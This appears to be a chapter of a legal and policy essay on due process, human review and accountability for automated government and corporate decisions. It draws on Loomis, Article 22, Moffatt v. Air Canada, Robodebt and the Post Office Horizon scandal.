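Three cases show how American courts have applied due process to software. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin sentencing case mentioned earlier, Eric Loomis argued that he could not challenge his risk score because its maker kept the method secret. The state's Supreme Court said he could check the answers and public records that went into it. This let him catch wrong inputs, but he still couldn't see how the program weighed his answers, so he couldn't find errors in the formula. The court also required warnings, barred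 judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give other reasons for the sentence.

In May 2017 a federal judge allowed a due process claim by Houston teachers to go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check that their performance scores were right. Their school district rated them using a private company's model, which compared pupils' test results with predictions. The district aimed to remove most of the teachers who scored badly. The company would not reveal its code, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores. Each teacher's score also depended on everyone else's, so correcting a single mistake could have changed ratings across the district.

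The judge rejected the separate argument that the model was too inaccurate to use, because the Constitution requires only that such a policy be rational. He suggested that the company could keep its secrets, but that the district might then have to stop using the scores to dismiss people. The case settled before trial that October, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores the teachers could not verify.

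The benefits case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, concerned a formula that Idaho used to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking cuts because the state's notices didn't properly explain them. The following year the trial judge found the formula's results so unreliable that using them violated due process. The state had discarded most of the records it had collected to build the formula.

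None of these courts required a person to make the initial decision. The courts in Houston and Idaho asked whether people could understand and test the decision. This fits Caputo's account of American administrative law, in which courts that can't redo an agency's technical work rely on records and reasons instead. The approach is effective against a secret formula, but it is expensive because the teachers needed an expert and Idaho's claimants needed years of litigation.

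States have begun to add rights against companies. From January 2027, California's privacy regulations will require larger businesses to tell people when they use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those on jobs, loans or housing. People can generally opt out, unless the business lets them appeal to a human with the power to overturn the result. These regulations would not help Ruiz, whose dispute is with a city. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, delayed it, and replaced it in 2026 before it took effect. The new version provides for human review of some adverse decisions and is also due to begin in January 2027.

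### A benefit stopped in 20 seconds

Suppose that each of these systems in turn governs Ruiz's grant, and that in the Canadian version a federal department pays it.

| Law | What helps Ruiz | What could defeat her |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | An explanation, and a review by an official | A court accepts the clerk's click as a human decision |
| EU, Article 86 | An explanation, whatever the clerk did | The program only applies fixed rules, or the grace period covers it |
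| Britain | Human review, unless the clerk's part was "meaningful" | She can't show how little the clerk did |
| Canada | An explanation and a way to challenge the result | A grant this small probably falls in level I or II, so no human has to decide |
| United States | Notice with reasons, and a hearing | She misses the deadline to ask for one |

American law may protect her best, although it includes no right to a human decision. The grant is based on need, like the welfare payments in *Goldberg*, so she has a good argument for a hearing before the city stops paying. A court might, however, think $80 a month too little to justify one. At the hearing she could show her pay slips, however long the clerk had spent on her file.

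Her position would be weaker if she were applying for the grant for the first time. American courts clearly treat a benefit as property once someone is receiving it, but the Supreme Court has never settled whether applicants have the same protection. European law makes no such distinction, since an automatic refusal can affect someone as much as a stopped payment.

In Europe, she has a good argument under SCHUFA. If clerks confirm almost every recommendation, the city "draws strongly" on the program, and the program's output could count as the decision. But SCHUFA involved two companies, and the CJEU reasoned partly that neither would have been able or obliged to explain the refusal. A city that runs its own program has the information to explain a refusal. A court might still extend the ruling to stop cities from evading Article 22, but that would go a step further than the CJEU did.

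### The trouble with "solely"

The word "solely" in Article 22 makes a person's rights depend on whether a human takes part in the decision, which the organisation controls. Suppose the program recommends 10,000 stops a year and a clerk who costs $30 an hour confirms each one in 20 seconds. The confirmations would take about 56 hours and cost roughly $1,670, or 17 cents a case. If they were enough to make the decisions human, the city could escape Article 22 at that price. A proper 15-minute check would cost $7.50 a case, or $75,000 a year.

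In 2017, European data protection authorities adopted guidance that token human involvement in a decision doesn't count. Under the guidance, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had cut off drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that it had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

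California's regulations put the test into law: human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Ruiz's clerk fails the second part. Tests like this are a clear improvement, but applying them requires finding out what the clerk did. Ruiz sees only a letter signed with an official's name, and she won't learn about the 20 seconds unless the city keeps logs and has to produce them. It would help if the agency had to prove meaningful involvement, as Uber in effect had to, and publish how often its staff reject the program's recommendations.

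Even with a good definition, Article 22 can oddly give different rights to people harmed by the same error. Suppose a second clerk spends 15 minutes reading the whole file and still misses the payroll error. The decision plainly involves a human, so Article 22 gives Ruiz no right to contest it, although the same error has lost her the same $80 a month. She would have to rely on whatever appeal the benefits law provides. Experiments on human review suggest that diligence sometimes makes errors less likely, but a person who suffers one of the remaining errors needs a remedy just as much.

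Article 86 and the Canadian directive avoid the problem by covering software that only contributes to a decision. The objection to such broad coverage is that software now contributes to almost every official decision, so an agency might have to write explanations for millions of people who don't want them. Requiring explanations only on request, or only for decisions that go against the person, would keep that burden manageable.

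### Do these rights delay good decisions?

Most people who apply for a benefit want a quick yes, and a rule that a human must decide first makes all of them wait. Suppose 10,000 families apply for heating grants in November. Ten officials, each reading files for 30 hours a week and spending 15 minutes on each file, would need more than eight weeks to decide them all. A computer program could pay every family it identified as eligible on the first day. This delay illustrates Huq's complaint that insisting on human judgement can leave people worse off.

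The objection is strong against a rule requiring human decisions from the start, but much weaker against a right to human review afterwards, because only people who are unhappy with the result use that right. European and British law mostly provides for review afterwards.

A government can also automate approvals but leave refusals to officers, as Canada's immigration department has done when assessing eligibility for routine visitor visas. If the city did the same and its program approved 7,000 of the 10,000 applications, those families would still get a quick approval. Officials would have to read the other 3,000 files, which would take two and a half weeks.

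This doesn't work everywhere. In a dispute between a landlord and a tenant, approving one side's claim means refusing the other's. A mistaken approval can also hurt the recipient if the agency later demands the money back. And the officials would see only files that the program had declined to approve, so they might come to assume that something was wrong with all of them.

Stopping a payment is different because the payer is usually the one who gains from a quick decision. The city could keep paying until an official has checked Ruiz's file, which would let her keep her heating on in January if the program is wrong, as it is here. If the program is right and the check takes a month, the city loses $80, some of which it may recover.

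## Who answers for the harm when software decides wrongly?

The maxim that a computer can never be held accountable, and must therefore never make a management decision, is usually attributed to a 1979 IBM training slide. Willison (2025) investigated its origin in *A computer can never be held accountable*. A picture of the page seems to have first appeared online in February 2017, in a tweet by someone who said it came from internal IBM training. The page was reportedly found among their father's work papers, and a flood destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's archivist searched for it several times without success, though branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived.

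The slide may well be genuine, but the date and the connection with IBM rest on one person's word. IBM's website has since quoted the line as coming from a 1979 training manual, which makes the attribution look better supported than it is.

The maxim's premise is fair, because nobody can fine a program or make it afraid of losing its job. But its conclusion follows only if giving a decision to a computer leaves no person accountable for it. If the head of the grants office has to answer for every letter the program sends Ana Ruiz, the maxim gives no reason to switch the program off.

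### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think nobody can be held accountable for what certain machines do. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that people traditionally held a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it did. He concluded that it would be wrong to hold them morally or legally responsible for a machine that learns, because they can't predict, even in principle, how it will behave. In his view, society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

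Suppose the city replaces its rule-based program with a learned model. The model learns from ten years of files that people who apply in the last week of the month seldom qualify, and it refuses Ruiz partly for that reason. Nobody wrote that rule or knew to look for it. On Matthias's view, neither the developer nor the city could fairly be blamed.

But the city did know that the model would be wrong about somebody. We blame an owner who leaves a bad-tempered dog loose by the front gate, even if they couldn't predict which visitor it would bite. We can likewise blame the city for sending out refusals without testing the model on past cases or giving people an easy way to appeal. If the city did both and the model still failed Ruiz, perhaps nobody did anything wrong. That would leave a gap in blame, though a much smaller one than Matthias described. The law can still require someone to pay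 for the harm without finding them at fault.

Matthias's argument hardly applies to rule-executing software. Officials chose Robodebt's averaging formula, the Post Office chose Horizon, and both kept using them despite repeated warnings. Responsibility was difficult to assign because so many people had a part in what happened.

### Many hands and the nearest human

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the outcome. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. She also criticised the habits of treating bugs as inevitable and blaming the computer, and objected that companies claimed ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* similarly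 says that complexity makes it harder to work out afterwards who was responsible.

When an organization divides up work, it also divides up knowledge. Suppose a city lawyer knows that the ordinance excludes child support but has never seen the program. The programmer knows that the program counts child support but has never read the ordinance. Their manager knows only that complaints have doubled. Together, the three know enough to see that the city is breaking the law, yet each can truthfully say they didn't know.

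When an automated system causes harm, the blame sometimes falls on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over the system. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, called this person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator similarly protects the system's makers and its reputation.

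In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and failed to predict her path. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer was driving, and had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation. She shared the blame, because investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber should have expected safety drivers' attention to wander when the cars nearly always drove themselves.

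Subpostmasters are a clearer example. They were blamed for shortfalls at their tills, although they had no control over Horizon's code and no access to its logs.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Air Canada once tried to place responsibility on its software. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It answered that he could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied within the 90 days with a screenshot of the chat, but the airline refused his claim.

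In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia treated false information from an airline's chatbot as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it had carelessly given him false information, and that he had reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. It found that the airline was responsible for what the chatbot told people because the chatbot was part of its website, and that customers didn't have to check one part of the website against another.

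Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees, about 15 months after buying the tickets. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Moffatt had the advantage of a short, clear false statement and a screenshot of it. Even so, the tribunal's approach is a good answer to Matthias on compensation. The tribunal asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make its information accurate, not whether anyone there could have predicted the chatbot's answer. The airline could be expected to take that care whatever kind of program produced the answer.

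### What a claimant has to prove

Someone with a larger loss has several possible routes, which overlap and vary between countries.

| Route | What the claimant or prosecutor must prove | Usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A promise, a breach and a loss | Benefit claimants rarely have a contract with the agency or its supplier |
| Unjust enrichment | The defendant took money with no legal basis for keeping it | It only returns the money |
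| Negligence | A duty of care, carelessness, and harm that resulted | Courts are cautious about purely financial losses |
| Misfeasance in public office | An official knew the act was unlawful and harmful, or was reckless about both | Proving what the official knew |
| Product liability | A defective product that caused injury or damaged property | Lost money alone doesn't count |
| Criminal law | Usually a guilty state of mind, beyond reasonable doubt | No one person may have known enough |

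Contract law helped the subpostmasters in *Bates v Post Office* because they had contracts with the organisation that harmed them. The judge held that those contracts obliged the Post Office to deal with them in good faith. The subpostmasters had no contract with Fujitsu, which supplied the software. The Post Office did, but it had spent years telling courts that the software was robust, so it was badly placed to sue Fujitsu for selling it a faulty system.

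If the contractor's faulty loop costs Ruiz her $400, she can't sue the contractor for breach of contract, because she has no contract with it. She could sue for negligence, but a court might well say that the contractor owed its duty to the city and that she has lost only money. Unjust enrichment doesn't fit either, since the city never took anything from her. It fitted Robodebt much better, because the government had collected money it had no right to, and the victims could demand it back without proving carelessness or dishonesty.

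Misfeasance in public office is the hardest of the civil claims to prove. Beach listed its elements when he approved the Robodebt settlement. A public officer must have exceeded their legal power while supposedly performing their duties. The officer must have known that the act was unlawful or been recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and must have intended harm, known it was likely, or been recklessly indifferent to the risk. The act must also have caused the claimant's loss. The lawyer, the programmer and the manager in the child support example would all escape liability unless one had deliberately avoided finding out what the others knew. Judges face a similar problem in contract cases such as *Quoine*, where they had to ask what a programmer had known.

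If an official commits misfeasance, the government will often have to pay for it. Beach thought this part of the Robodebt case would not have been difficult, because the officials were employees doing their jobs and the government kept the proceeds.

Criminal liability is harder still to establish. Under English law, a witness commits perjury only by stating on oath something they know to be false or don't believe to be true. An engineer who wrongly told a jury that Horizon was reliable did not commit perjury if they sincerely believed it.

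### Software as a product in the European Union

Under product liability, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The EU has had such a rule since 1985, but lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software that people download or use online. A new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, settles this by treating software, including AI systems, as a product however the supplier delivers it. The main exception is free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The directive is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

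A manufacturer can no longer avoid liability by arguing that the product was fine when it left the factory if the defect came from an update, or the lack of a security update, that was within its control. It can still generally argue that the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that could matter a good deal for learned models.

The rules on proof are probably the biggest change. The claimant still has the burden of proof, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence once the claim is plausible. The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If an insulin pump delivers 20 units when its settings call for two, the patient doesn't have to find the bad line of code, and the manufacturer has to show that something else went wrong.

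If the technology is so complex that a claimant would have excessive difficulty proving a defect or its link with the harm, they need only show that either is likely. The court will then presume it unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The subpostmasters had no such help in the English courts.

Yet the new directive would have done little for most victims of Horizon or Robodebt, even if it had applied in Britain and Australia. It covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss such as a false debt. It does cover medically recognised psychological harm, so someone who became ill over a false debt might have a claim. But a product is defective only if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and a court might not consider accounting software unsafe.

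The European Commission had planned a second law that might have covered some of these losses. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, dealt with fault-based claims, including those against both users and makers of AI systems. A court could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems. In some cases it would also have presumed that a defendant's proven fault had caused the system's output. Businesses objected to another layer of rules, and in February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People who lose money to a faulty AI decision must therefore rely on 27 sets of national law. But the proposal covered only AI, so a program like Robodebt's might have fallen outside it.

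### The price of what officials knew

Robodebt's victims received two settlements for the same unlawful formula. The first, in June 2021, was for about A$112 million, on top of refunds of the money the government had taken. That averages less than A$300 for each of the roughly 381,000 people who had paid. The victims' lawyers had alleged that the government knew it was acting unlawfully, but the judge who approved the settlement thought it more likely that the government had blundered than conspired.

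Then the Royal Commission made thousands of documents public, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. In September 2024 two victims, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, applied to appeal against the 2021 settlement so that they could bring a claim for misfeasance. They alleged that five senior officials in two departments had known the scheme was unlawful or hadn't cared whether it was. The government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, made up of A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million to run the payment scheme. The court approved the deal in June 2026. Because of the deal, the appeal never took place and no court has ruled on the allegation.

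The evidence about what officials knew changed between the two settlements, while the formula stayed the same. That change in evidence seems to have been worth several times the original sum.

If the warehouse worker in the earlier example had repaid the false A$2,275 debt, they would have received a refund and could now claim another A$1,750 without evidence. Someone who repaid nothing can get A$1,000 by showing that the demand caused them loss. People with more serious losses can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers relatives who became ill after a death that a Robodebt had contributed to. Beach expected the last individual payments by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

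Individuals have been held less accountable. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had broken the public service's code of conduct. It could not discipline those who had already left. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officers of another department in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

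The commission didn't refer either of them for prosecution, because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions had come from its own investigation, and prosecutors can't use those. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that the commission can compel people to answer questions even if the answers incriminate them, and in return nobody can use those answers to prosecute them. Under this arrangement, Australia probably learned more about what happened than a criminal trial would have revealed, but had less chance of punishing anyone.

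The other four, including Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. According to Monash Lens, the commission thought Morrison was entitled to rely on his department's advice. That may be right as a finding about corruption. But if ministers can rely on officials, and the officials have left by the time anyone asks, no one is held responsible, even when the system involves no machine learning.

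### Horizon's bill

Parliament dealt with most of the Horizon convictions itself. An Act of May 2024 quashed all those in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met set conditions, without a court reviewing each one. By late 2025, officials had assessed 1,002 people and found that 611 had at least one conviction quashed, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Victims* (2026). A separate Scottish Act had quashed 64 convictions by February 2026, according to the Scottish Government's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024 implementation*.

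Even a blanket law missed some people. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports that 174 people hadn't answered the ministry's letters about their convictions. A lawyer for claimants suggested that trauma and mistrust had left many unable to deal with the letters. Devlin's *Fujitsu refuses to say how much money it will pay* describes the case of Glenys Eaton and her husband, who were both prosecuted over the same alleged crime. His conviction was quashed, but hers was quashed only after they spent £5,000 on a barrister to challenge the decision.

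By 30 September 2026, over 14,000 people had received about £1,731 million in redress, and 87% of the claims received had been settled, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. By 31 July, about £704 million had been paid in fixed sums, averaging roughly £75,000, to people without convictions who had covered false shortfalls or suffered in other ways, according to *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). Fixed sums spare people from having to prove old losses, but some may accept less than they are owed. The government was due to open a review in November for people who thought they had accepted too little.

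Of the 555 claimants in the *Bates* litigation, who exposed the scandal, 63 still had no final settlement in July 2026, more than six years after they won. The Post Office had settled the court case in December 2019 for £57.75 million, most of which went to lawyers and the investors who had funded the claim. It had spent about £100 million of public money defending itself, according to Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu UK pays staff bonuses*.

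Fujitsu accepted in January 2024 that it was "morally obligated" to contribute to Post Office redress. Two years later, a director told MPs that the company had set nothing aside and would decide how much to pay after seeing the public inquiry's report. By May 2026 it had still paid nothing. LBC's *MPs criticise Fujitsu for not contributing ‘a penny’ to Post Office redress* quotes Liam Byrne, chair of the parliamentary business and trade committee, complaining that the company was profiting from public contracts while taxpayers covered the cost. Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* reports that the committee asked again in June for an immediate interim payment. A Computer Weekly headline of 11 November, listed on NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*, suggested that a decision was coming "very soon".

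Fujitsu's moral obligation to pay has no deadline. The company can wait for the inquiry because no court has ordered it to pay and ministers have so far chosen to negotiate.

The police are also waiting for the inquiry. They began assessing possible perjury by Fujitsu staff in 2020, after the judge in *Bates* raised concerns about their evidence in criminal trials. They are now also investigating Post Office staff and possible attempts to pervert the course of justice. Rowe reports, in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*, that the police said in an update of 30 November 2026 that they were focusing on 15 suspects out of more than 50 people of interest, and had interviewed 12 of the 15 under caution. Prosecutors have not yet had to decide whether to charge anyone.

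The police team investigating the Post Office had 135 people and hoped to reach 200 by April. Earlier in the year its commander had said it would need 210 to have files ready for prosecutors by late 2027 or early 2028. Without more staff the work could take up to five years longer, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. Storey reports in *Post Office Horizon scandal could see manslaughter charges brought* that the police are also considering corporate manslaughter charges. For that offence prosecutors would have to link a death to a gross failure in how senior managers ran the organisation, which would be difficult.

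### Who paid, and how long it took

| | Robodebt | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Harm began | 2015 | 1999 |
| Court order or judgment rejecting the basis of the claims | November 2019 | December 2019 |
| Compensation | A$112 million, then up to A$475 million | About £1,731 million by September 2026 |
| Who paid | Taxpayers | Taxpayers, with nothing from Fujitsu by May 2026 |
| Findings against individuals | Two for serious corrupt conduct, 12 for breaches of the public service code | No criminal convictions, 15 suspects |
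| Still to come | Last payments by July 2028 | Police files, with a target of late 2027 or early 2028 |

Organisations compensated victims long before anyone established which individuals were at fault. This order makes sense for the victims, who need money more than they need someone to blame. But taxpayers, including the victims, funded the public compensation, so it did little to deter the officials and managers involved, some of whom will have retired before they are investigated.

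### Would it have helped to name someone in advance?

Investigators spent years working out who had been responsible for what. British financial regulators try to settle that question before anything goes wrong. After the 2008 crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame by pointing to collective decisions and claiming not to know what was happening below them. Since March 2016, the Senior Managers Regime has required banks to give each senior manager a written statement of their responsibilities, and regulators must approve the manager before they take up the role. If the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

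Parliament originally passed a stricter version, which made managers prove they had taken reasonable steps. Ministers dropped that requirement before it could have much effect, and the regulator now has to prove that managers did not take such steps.

The bank TSB was a good test of how the regime applies to software. In April 2018 TSB moved the records of 5.2 million customers to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in December 2022. The following April they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. Another company in the same group had supplied the software. Abarca was fined because he hadn't made sure the bank properly checked whether that company was ready, and had accepted its assurances too easily.

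The fine took five years, which is slow, but the regulator didn't have to prove that Abarca knew the system would fail. It only had to prove that overseeing the supplier was his job and that he hadn't done it with reasonable care. That standard deals with the problem of divided knowledge. At Australia's human services department, the official in charge of internal reviews could say she had never read a 2017 ruling against the debts. If one named person had had a duty to read those rulings, failing to read them would have been an offence, so it could not have served as an excuse.

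A signed statement might also have helped with the evidence. Suppose an official in Robodebt's department had been required in March 2015 to certify that the new method of calculating income complied with the Social Security Act. An honest official would have asked the lawyers, who already had doubts. If the official had lied, prosecutors could have used the signed statement, since it was an ordinary document and not an answer given under compulsion.

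There is less evidence that such regimes prevent harm. In a review published by the Bank of England's regulator in 2020, about 95% of the firms surveyed said that the new rules had improved people's behaviour, but firms have an obvious reason to give their own regulator favourable answers. Regulators have fined very few senior managers under the regime, which could mean that it works or that they rarely enforce it.

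The size of the penalty may not be enough either. Take an invented manager who will get a £40,000 bonus for launching on time. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the launch will fail, and a 25% chance that regulators will fine her £80,000 if it does:

0.2 × 0.25 × £80,000 = £4,000

The expected fine is a tenth of the bonus. Losing her reputation and future jobs would probably worry her more, but that threat deters her only if she will still be working when the regulator acts.

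Naming someone can also create the crumple zone that Elish warned about. A department could name a middle manager who has no power to stop the system and no budget to test it, then blame that person when it fails. British government departments already hold someone more senior accountable for spending. The top official in each is its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends money and must ask the minister for a written order before approving improper spending. This arrangement existed throughout the Horizon prosecutions but didn't expose them, presumably because an official responsible for a whole department's money wasn't looking at error logs from post office tills.

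Fujitsu employees put their names to Horizon's reliability in witness statements for the prosecutions, but this did not stop courts from convicting people. The signatures did not help Seema Misra at her trial, though police are now using them to help work out whom to interview.

A named official also has a reason not to look for faults, because any they find will be in their own area. The TSB case suggests avoiding this by judging the official on the steps they took, not on whether the software failed. An official who arranged never to see the tribunal's rulings would then be at risk, but one who read them, reported the problem and asked to suspend the program would be safe even if ministers ignored the request.
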